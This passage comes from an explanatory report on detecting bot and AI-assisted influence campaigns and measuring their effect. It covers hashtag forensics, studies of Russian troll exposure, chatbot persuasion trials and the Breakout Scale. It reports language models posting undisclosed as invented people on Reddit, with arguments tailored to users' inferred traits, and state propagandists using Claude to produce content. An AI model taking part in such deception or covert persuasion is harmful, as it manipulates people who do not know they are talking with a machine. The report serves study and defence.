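Anthropic put the campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads. This is the lowest category, for activity that stays within one community on one platform. Anthropic found no sign of genuine interest in the campaign. It also concluded that the campaign hadn't reached or influenced any real people, but this is less certain because Anthropic doesn't have the platform's records of who saw the posts.

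On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics under #SudanIslamists that linked Sudan's Muslim Brotherhood to instability in the region. Anthropic connected the accounts to an operation that used about 300 fake influencer accounts, and attributed the operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because it was active on several platforms, but couldn't confirm that it drew broad public attention or affected policy.

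The matching graphics show only that the accounts coordinated. The evidence of deception comes from the operation's internal reports, which called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset" even though the network was centrally funded.

### Five checks on a suspicious hashtag

An investigator can start by finding **who posted first**. A genuine trend often begins with an event or a popular user, while the Turkish attacks began with hundreds of unconnected accounts that gave no reason for using the keyword. This check needs nearly complete data, because a 1 per cent sample has only a 1 per cent chance of containing the first post.

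The investigator should next count **how many separate accounts** took part. A high number isn't enough to show that the popularity is real, because each Turkish attack used hundreds of accounts that posted the keyword once each. The investigator should also check whether the same accounts appear in other trends. If two unrelated tags each attract 500 accounts at random from a million users, they will share 0.25 accounts on average. An overlap of 300 would strongly suggest a common operator, unless both tags came from the same fan club or party.

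The third check is **how much of the early activity users deleted**. People often delete posts, but independent users rarely delete hundreds about the same subject within minutes of each other. Investigators must collect posts as they appear or use an archive that records deletions. They also need to separate users' deletions from the platform's removals, as Elmas and colleagues did by asking Twitter what their archive recorded. The public archive they used ends in January 2023, so it doesn't cover later trends.

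Then the investigator compares **how similar the posts are**, using the measures for finding accounts that act together. Exact matching would have missed most of the Turkish posts, because 5,538 of the 5,701 that the researchers examined were different. But they had the same form, a list of words that didn't make a sentence. A language model can now write 50 sensible posts instead of word lists, so timing and deletions have become more useful clues than wording. The investigator should also compare pictures separately, as the Sudanese graphics show.

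The last check is **whether the activity outlasts the burst**. One Turkish hashtag advertised a café, and only the attackers' accounts used it. A slogan for the opposition's candidate in the 2019 Istanbul election also began with an attack, but popular users then adopted it and the wider public joined in. Continued activity by new accounts shows that people took up a hashtag, even if its start was fake. Time on the trending list is less informative, because attacked trends stayed there for a median of 105 minutes, versus 60 for other trends that entered the top ten.

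### What hashtags still do

Hashtags now have less influence on what people see. In December 2024, Elon Musk asked X users to stop using them because "the system doesn't need them anymore", according to Soap Central's *Seems silly and pointless*. Six months later he banned them from ads, calling them an "esthetic nightmare" in a post quoted in Advertising Law Updates' *X Bans Hashtags in Ads*.

The ban didn't cover ordinary posts or trends (Techweez, 2025). Users can still search for hashtags, and X recommends no more than two per post, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

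X's main feed depends mostly on signals other than hashtags. PPC Land describes code that X released in January 2026, in which a model based on Grok, the company's AI, uses each user's past activity to predict what they will engage with. X had removed the features that engineers used to write by hand. But Gregor Wiedemann warns in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the code is less transparent than it seems. So outsiders can't easily tell whether a hashtag still affects what the feed shows.

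Instagram cut its limit from 30 hashtags per post to five in December 2025, according to Business Today's *No more 'hashtag stuffing'* (2025). Instagram head Adam Mosseri said hashtags help people find posts through search but don't increase reach, as My Mobile India's *Instagram Limits Hashtags to Five Per Post and Reel* reports. Instagram has also stopped letting users follow hashtags.

TikTok introduced a limit of five hashtags per post without a formal announcement, and Meta's Threads allows only one topic tag, according to Search Engine Land's *TikTok limits posts to five hashtags*. Social Media Today explains that TikTok's software now infers users' interests from what they engage with. But TikTok still analyses hashtags to learn which topics are trending, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Limits Hashtags As Algorithms Become More Sophisticated*.

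These limits make it harder to hijack many tags with one post, but they don't prevent 400 accounts from posting the same tag. They also change the hashtag networks that researchers use to map associations. A post with k hashtags creates k(k − 1)/2 links, so the maximum on Instagram fell from 435 links per post to 10. A post on Threads creates none. If an Instagram network became sparser after December 2025, the new limit could explain it even if users' ideas hadn't changed.

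Collecting posts by hashtag is also riskier if ordinary users stop using hashtags while campaigners keep using them. Suppose 100,000 posts discuss an electricity tariff, and 5,000 of them contain a hashtag. Bots wrote 2,000 of the posts with hashtags and 1,000 of the others. A researcher who searched only by hashtag would conclude that bots wrote 40 per cent of the debate, when they wrote 3 per cent. Searching for ordinary phrases, names and links as well would show that the bots' share was much smaller.

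## Testing whether exposure changed anyone

An investigator who has traced a hashtag to a network of bots can count the bots' posts and perhaps estimate how many people saw them, but neither number shows whether the posts changed what anyone thinks or does.

Twitter counted 288 million views of posts by Russian influence accounts in two and a half months around the 2016 American election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 32 million Americans had at least one such post in their timelines over eight months. That estimate counts someone who scrolled past a single post the same as someone who read a thousand.

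Likes and followers have the same weakness, since they may come from people who already agreed or from other fake accounts. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta judged one Iranian campaign to have "moderate" reach and "meaningful but limited" engagement. Neither rating shows what the audience thought of the campaign.

To show influence, an investigator has to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't. Suppose 60 per cent of those who saw a campaign's posts support independence, compared with 45 per cent of those who didn't, and that an earlier survey of the same people found 58 and 44 per cent. Support rose by two points in the first group and one point in the second, so the posts can explain about one point of the 15-point gap. That point could also come from something else, such as the newspapers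 the first group reads. The most reliable test is to choose at random who sees the posts, because any other differences between the groups are then due to chance.

Small effects are also hard to detect, even though a shift of one percentage point can decide an election. If about half of people support independence, a simple experiment needs roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference. Few studies come close to that size, though surveying the same people before and after reduces the number needed.

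### Five ways a campaign could work

A campaign can fail to persuade anyone and still have an effect, so the investigator has to decide what to measure.

| Route | What the campaign changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A reader's own opinion or vote | Ask the same people before and after |
| False majority | A reader's idea of what most people think | Ask readers to estimate other people's opinions |
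| Anger | A reader's feelings about the other side | Ask for a rating of the other party from 0 to 100 |
| Silence | Whether a target keeps speaking in public | Count the target's posts before and after an attack |
| Attention | What journalists and the public discuss | Measure a story's share of posts, searches or news coverage |

A fake account can anger people who have little contact with it. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) suggests that someone might watch a trusted friend argue with a troll posing as a supporter of the other party, and come away with a worse opinion of that party.

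The main worry about silence is that harassment will cause it. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to attack politicians, academics and journalists with abuse that looks spontaneous. They warn that the targets may leave public life before anyone establishes that the accounts were fake. An opinion survey of the wider public would not detect this damage.

### Bots that spread hashtags

*Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes the most direct experiment with bots on a real platform, now more than a decade old. Graduate students in Denmark built 39 bots for a course. The bots posed as residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, were active during Californian hours and gathered about 25,000 followers. When a user followed one bot, the others tried to get that user to follow them too, so many people followed several.

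Between 15 November and 2 December 2014, the bots promoted eight new hashtags, including #getyourflushot, #highfiveastranger and #BanksySF, which spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. For each hashtag, every bot posted two messages of its own, retweeted others, and recorded which followers retweeted the material.

The hashtags were new to Twitter, so followers could hardly have spread them without the bots. This makes the experiment good evidence that bots can get users to pass on a message. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether it matters how many different accounts a message comes from, and they compared two models to find out.

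In simple contagion, every tweet has the same independent chance of working:

probability of a retweet = 1 − (1 − ρq)ᴺ

N is the number of tweets sent to the user, q is the chance that the user sees each one, and ρ is the chance that the user retweets a tweet after seeing it. If q is 0.2 and ρ is 0.05, a user sent ten tweets has about a 10 per cent chance of retweeting at least one, whether the tweets come from one bot or from ten.

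In complex contagion, the probability of adoption depends on the number of different sources. It is low with one or two sources and rises steeply around some threshold. If q, the chance that a user reads any given tweet, is 0.2, a user who gets ten tweets from one bot sees at most one source, while a user who gets one tweet from each of ten bots has a 62 per cent chance of seeing at least two.

Complex contagion fitted the retweets better at every value of q that the researchers tried. This supports the fear that an operator with many accounts can have more influence than one with a single prolific account, and it fits the idea that people respond to what looks like a majority.

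However, users weren't randomly assigned to follow one bot or several. Someone who follows back any stranger may also retweet more freely, which would make several sources look more effective than they are. Some followers may have been bots themselves, since the students' bots had first sought out accounts that automatically follow back. Mønsted and colleagues also measured only sharing, so they don't know whether anyone who retweeted #getyourflushot got a flu shot, or whether those who passed on the Banksy rumour believed it.

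### Contact with Russia's Internet Research Agency

Researchers can't ethically send real propaganda to voters, so the best evidence on whether it changes political opinions comes from people who happened to come across it. Two studies examined contact with accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm. Employees wrote the posts for many of these accounts, and Schroeder and colleagues call the agency's 2016 operation "human-driven". The results therefore apply more to fake accounts in general than to automated ones.

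Bail and colleagues used a YouGov survey of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week, conducted in October and November 2017. Twitter gave the researchers a list of 4,256 accounts that the agency had run, which let them identify the respondents who had interacted with one. They counted it as an interaction if a respondent liked or retweeted a troll's post, followed a troll, or had a friend who mentioned one.

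After leaving out people who had met trolls before the first survey, the researchers compared 44 people who first did so between the surveys with 1,106 who didn't. They looked at six outcomes:

- how warmly respondents rated the other party;
- how unhappy they would be to work, socialise or become family with its supporters;
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative;
- how far they agreed with ten political statements;
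- how many political accounts they followed;
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side.

Contact with the trolls had no detectable effect on any of them. The people most likely to have interacted with trolls already followed mostly their own side and were very interested in politics, so they may have had little room to become more partisan.

Forty-four people is a small group, though. A simple comparison of 44 people with 1,106 has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations. If people's ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be about 7 points on the 100-point scale. The researchers' method used earlier answers and other facts about each person, which may have narrowed the margin. Versions of the analysis with more people gave the same result.

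Eady and colleagues studied the election itself. YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers also collected posts from every account these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and looked for those from influence accounts Twitter had identified.

Roughly one in every 1,800 posts came from Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. These averages don't show how unevenly the posts were spread across respondents. The last column below is estimated from the study's totals.

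| Respondents | Share of Russian posts received | Average posts per person in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (about 15 people) | 70% | 32,000 |
| Next 9% (about 135 people) | 28% | 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% (about 1,350 people) | 2% | 10 |

Most of the posts reached people through retweets by ordinary users they followed. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of them in their timelines as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

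Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines had changed more since April. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their voting. The estimated change in voting was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

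*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes conflicting evidence from a working paper, whose researchers found that users tweeted at a different rate and in a different tone after the agency's bots contacted them. But the researchers call this result correlational. If the bots picked people who were just becoming interested in the election, those people would probably have changed how they tweeted anyway.

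### What the null results exclude

A study that finds no effect is useful only if it could have detected one large enough to matter. Eady and colleagues tested this and could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 outcomes about issues and polarization. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is 6 points on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30.

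This rules out large changes in the opinions of people who received the posts, but not effects of the size that campaigns usually have. Eady and colleagues cite a large experiment in which targeted advertisements shifted opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations, a twentieth of the smallest effect their own test could rule out.

For votes, they compare their upper limit of 0.78 points with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win. His closest win was Michigan, by only about 0.2 points. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other also changes the margin by two votes, so the limit implies a change of up to 1.56 points among Twitter users. But only about 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the margin among all voters would have moved by at most about 0.33 points. That is more than Trump's margin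 in Michigan but less than his margin in any other state he won, and he would still have won the election without Michigan. The campaign could have worked better in one state than in the country as a whole, but the survey was too small to check.

The top 1 per cent of respondents had most of the Russian posts in their timelines, so the estimates depend heavily on about 15 unusual people. Undecided voters who received thousands of such posts might have reacted differently, but the data included hardly any such voters. The researchers also knew only which posts were available in each timeline, not which ones people read. The accounts that the average respondent followed produced about 3,500 posts a day, more than anyone would read.

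Neither study was an experiment, so bias could have cancelled out an effect in the opposite direction. The studies also cover only one platform and one operator. Bail told PsyPost, in *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization*, that his group couldn't draw conclusions about the 2016 election from its 2017 results and hadn't examined public trust or the news cycle.

Bail and colleagues are still right to criticise how others reached the opposite conclusion. They quote the Catalan study's warning about "affecting millions of people's voting behavior" and object that such claims rest largely on what accounts posted and how often people engaged with them. A modest null result from a real comparison is better evidence about opinions than a large number of retweets.

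Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked. Americans have argued for years about whether Russia decided the election, and that argument may have reduced trust in elections generally, even if the posts persuaded nobody.

### Changing what people talk about

Researchers at Clemson University measured attention instead of opinion. Two of them, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, explain the study in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The team followed 11 false stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The stories accused him or his wife of extravagant purchases, such as a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

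The campaign first published each invented story online, then used influencers to introduce it to communities likely to believe it. Ordinary users who didn't know its origin then repeated it.

The stories were easy to trace because they contained unusual words. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy together with Cartier before, and nobody could repeat that story without the word "Cartier". The researchers therefore didn't need to collect millions of posts, which has become difficult on X. They counted the posts that mentioned Zelenskyy before and after each story appeared, and calculated the share that also contained the story's unusual word. In the week after a story appeared, an average of about 8 per cent of the posts about him on X were about that story.

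This is strong evidence that the campaign changed the conversation. As with the students' new hashtags, the starting level was close to zero, so the increase has no other obvious explanation. Linvill argues that this kind of change can matter as much as persuasion, because politicians may mistake what people discuss for what they believe.

The 8 per cent still includes people who mocked or debunked the story, and presumably the campaign's own accounts. It may also overstate how well the campaign did as a whole, because the researchers picked well-documented stories with distinctive words, and stories that didn't spread are less likely to be well documented. Since Storm-1516 relied on influencers, the figure doesn't measure how well bots alone would have done.

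### Hostile posts in the feed

Other experiments test a single step by which bots might influence people. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party more. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers on X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days, the extension moved these posts up for some people and down for others, while comparison groups saw their feeds in the usual order.

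Seeing more or fewer of these posts changed people's feelings towards the other party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. Feeds were assigned at random, so this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of Russian trolls provide.

It shows that hostile posts can affect people through anger, but most of those posts presumably came from real people. To estimate what bots contribute, an investigator would need to know what share of the hostile posts in a feed bots wrote or pushed upwards. If bots were responsible for one hostile post in fifty, removing them should have a much smaller effect than the extension did.

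A correction may not fully undo the effect of a false story either. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a research review, describes experiments by Thorson in which misinformation still affected people's attitudes after they accepted that it was false. Thorson calls this a "belief echo". If the same applies to bots' stories, some people's opinions will still be affected after a platform exposes a campaign a week later.

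The review also includes an experiment in which 233 French students tapped a key as fast as they could before and after reading a fake news article. Reading it changed their tapping speed, but this effect of exposure is very different from a changed vote.

### Persuasion by language models

Most posts by bots are short, and readers can ignore them, but a language model can answer a reader's objections. Olejnik's *Weaponising AI for political persuasion* cites experiments around the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, in which a short conversation with a chatbot shifted voters' preferences more than professional campaign videos do. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

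In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) thinks the models' advantage comes more from producing large quantities of plausible information than from tailoring messages to someone's personality. If so, an operator wouldn't need detailed voter profiles. The information also doesn't all have to be true.

Chatbots can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), David Rand discusses experiments in which evidence-based conversations durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

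These trials show what a model can do once it has someone's attention, because the participants had agreed to take part and stayed for the whole conversation. A bot on X has to get a stranger to answer, then keep that person interested while others join in and disagree. If 10,000 people see a bot's reply and 20 start a conversation, an average shift of 4 points among those 20 won't have much effect on an election. An operator who impersonates a trusted friend, as in the Telegram case, has a better chance of getting answers.

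### The undisclosed test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion without that artificial setting on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Over several months ending in early 2025, their accounts posed as people and posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. The researchers told the users and volunteer moderators only after the experiment was over.

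Some of the comments were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the test, a model first guessed a user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, then adapted its argument to those traits. According to a draft of the study, the models' comments received deltas at three to six times the rate of comments by humans.

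The moderators objected that nobody had consented to the experiment and that the community's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm and that disclosure would have made the test impossible. They were right about disclosure, but that doesn't justify inventing a rape victim to argue with strangers, some of whom may have been victims themselves. The university's ethics commission had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university later issued a warning to the project's leader, and the researchers decided not to publish.

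The Danish students had also used undisclosed bots on real users, with approval from an ethics board at Indiana University. But their bots mostly spread friendly hashtags to followers and didn't use invented traumas to change anyone's opinions.

The unpublished result deserves little weight. The test didn't randomly assign posts to people and models, so the models may have answered earlier or picked posts whose writers were easier to convince. Everyone who posts in this community has also asked to hear the other side, unlike most people in a political argument. And a delta only records that someone said their view had changed that day, and the change may not last. The test does show that such accounts could take part in a community for months without its moderators stopping them.

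### Rating how far a campaign spreads

Investigators usually have to judge a campaign without an experiment, and often within days. Many use the Breakout Scale, which the disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo published in 2020. It rates a campaign by whether its messages have spread beyond where the operators first posted them.

| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
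| Two | It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each |
| Three | It spreads among several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media outside social media pick it up |
| Five | Celebrities or other very prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It leads to a change in policy or another concrete response, or to a call for violence |

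The scale helps because it relies on events that outsiders can observe. It also keeps a campaign with 100,000 posts from looking important if nobody outside the bot network repeated them. But only the top category comes close to measuring an effect. A campaign could reach Category Five because a famous singer repeats its story, even if the singer's fans ignore it, and a harassment campaign could drive its only target out of politics while staying in Category One.

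Among Anthropic's 2026 cases, the Kenyan campaign was rated Category One and the operation that used #SudanIslamists was rated Category Three. The higher rating reflects wider distribution, and neither is evidence that anyone changed their mind. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable or new, so their ratings can't show how far a typical AI-assisted campaign spreads.

### Will AI make campaigns more persuasive?

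DiResta's October 2026 assessment treats AI's effect on persuasion as an open question, but not its effect on production. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles.

An earlier study, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), supports the distinction. It examined a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after the site began using AI. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The extra articles would increase the site's influence only if people read more of them.

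Schroeder and colleagues are more worried than DiResta, although they accept that the 2016 Russian campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think it was held back partly because human work is slow and expensive, and that AI can reduce both the time and the cost. Their disagreement with DiResta is mainly about how far the existing evidence applies to the next campaign.

In 2016, Russian posts mostly reached a few heavy users who already supported Trump, and news media and politicians posted far more. These limits probably mattered more than cost. Cheaper writing does little to remove them, because users have no more time to read than before, and newspapers and politicians can use the same models. AI would make a bigger difference if agents could join communities of undecided people and talk with them. The chatbot trials suggest that those conversations could be persuasive,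 but nobody has shown that a group of agents can have enough of them with undecided people.

Simulations can't yet show whether exposure changed real people. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) presents a program that simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. It records who posted what, which agents saw it and how their "beliefs" then changed. But the program's users configure those beliefs and how they can change, so the results are little evidence about real people. The program could be more useful for testing investigators' methods, because the true effect inside a simulation is known and researchers can check whether a survey or a count of posts would have revealed it.

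Platforms could run a much better test. After finding a bot network, a platform could hide its posts from a random half of users immediately and from everyone else a few days later, then survey both groups. This would leave some users exposed to a known campaign for longer, so it would need independent ethical review and would be indefensible if the bots were posting threats or harassment. If the network mostly posts slogans, a few days' delay might be justified to find out whether the slogans have any effect.
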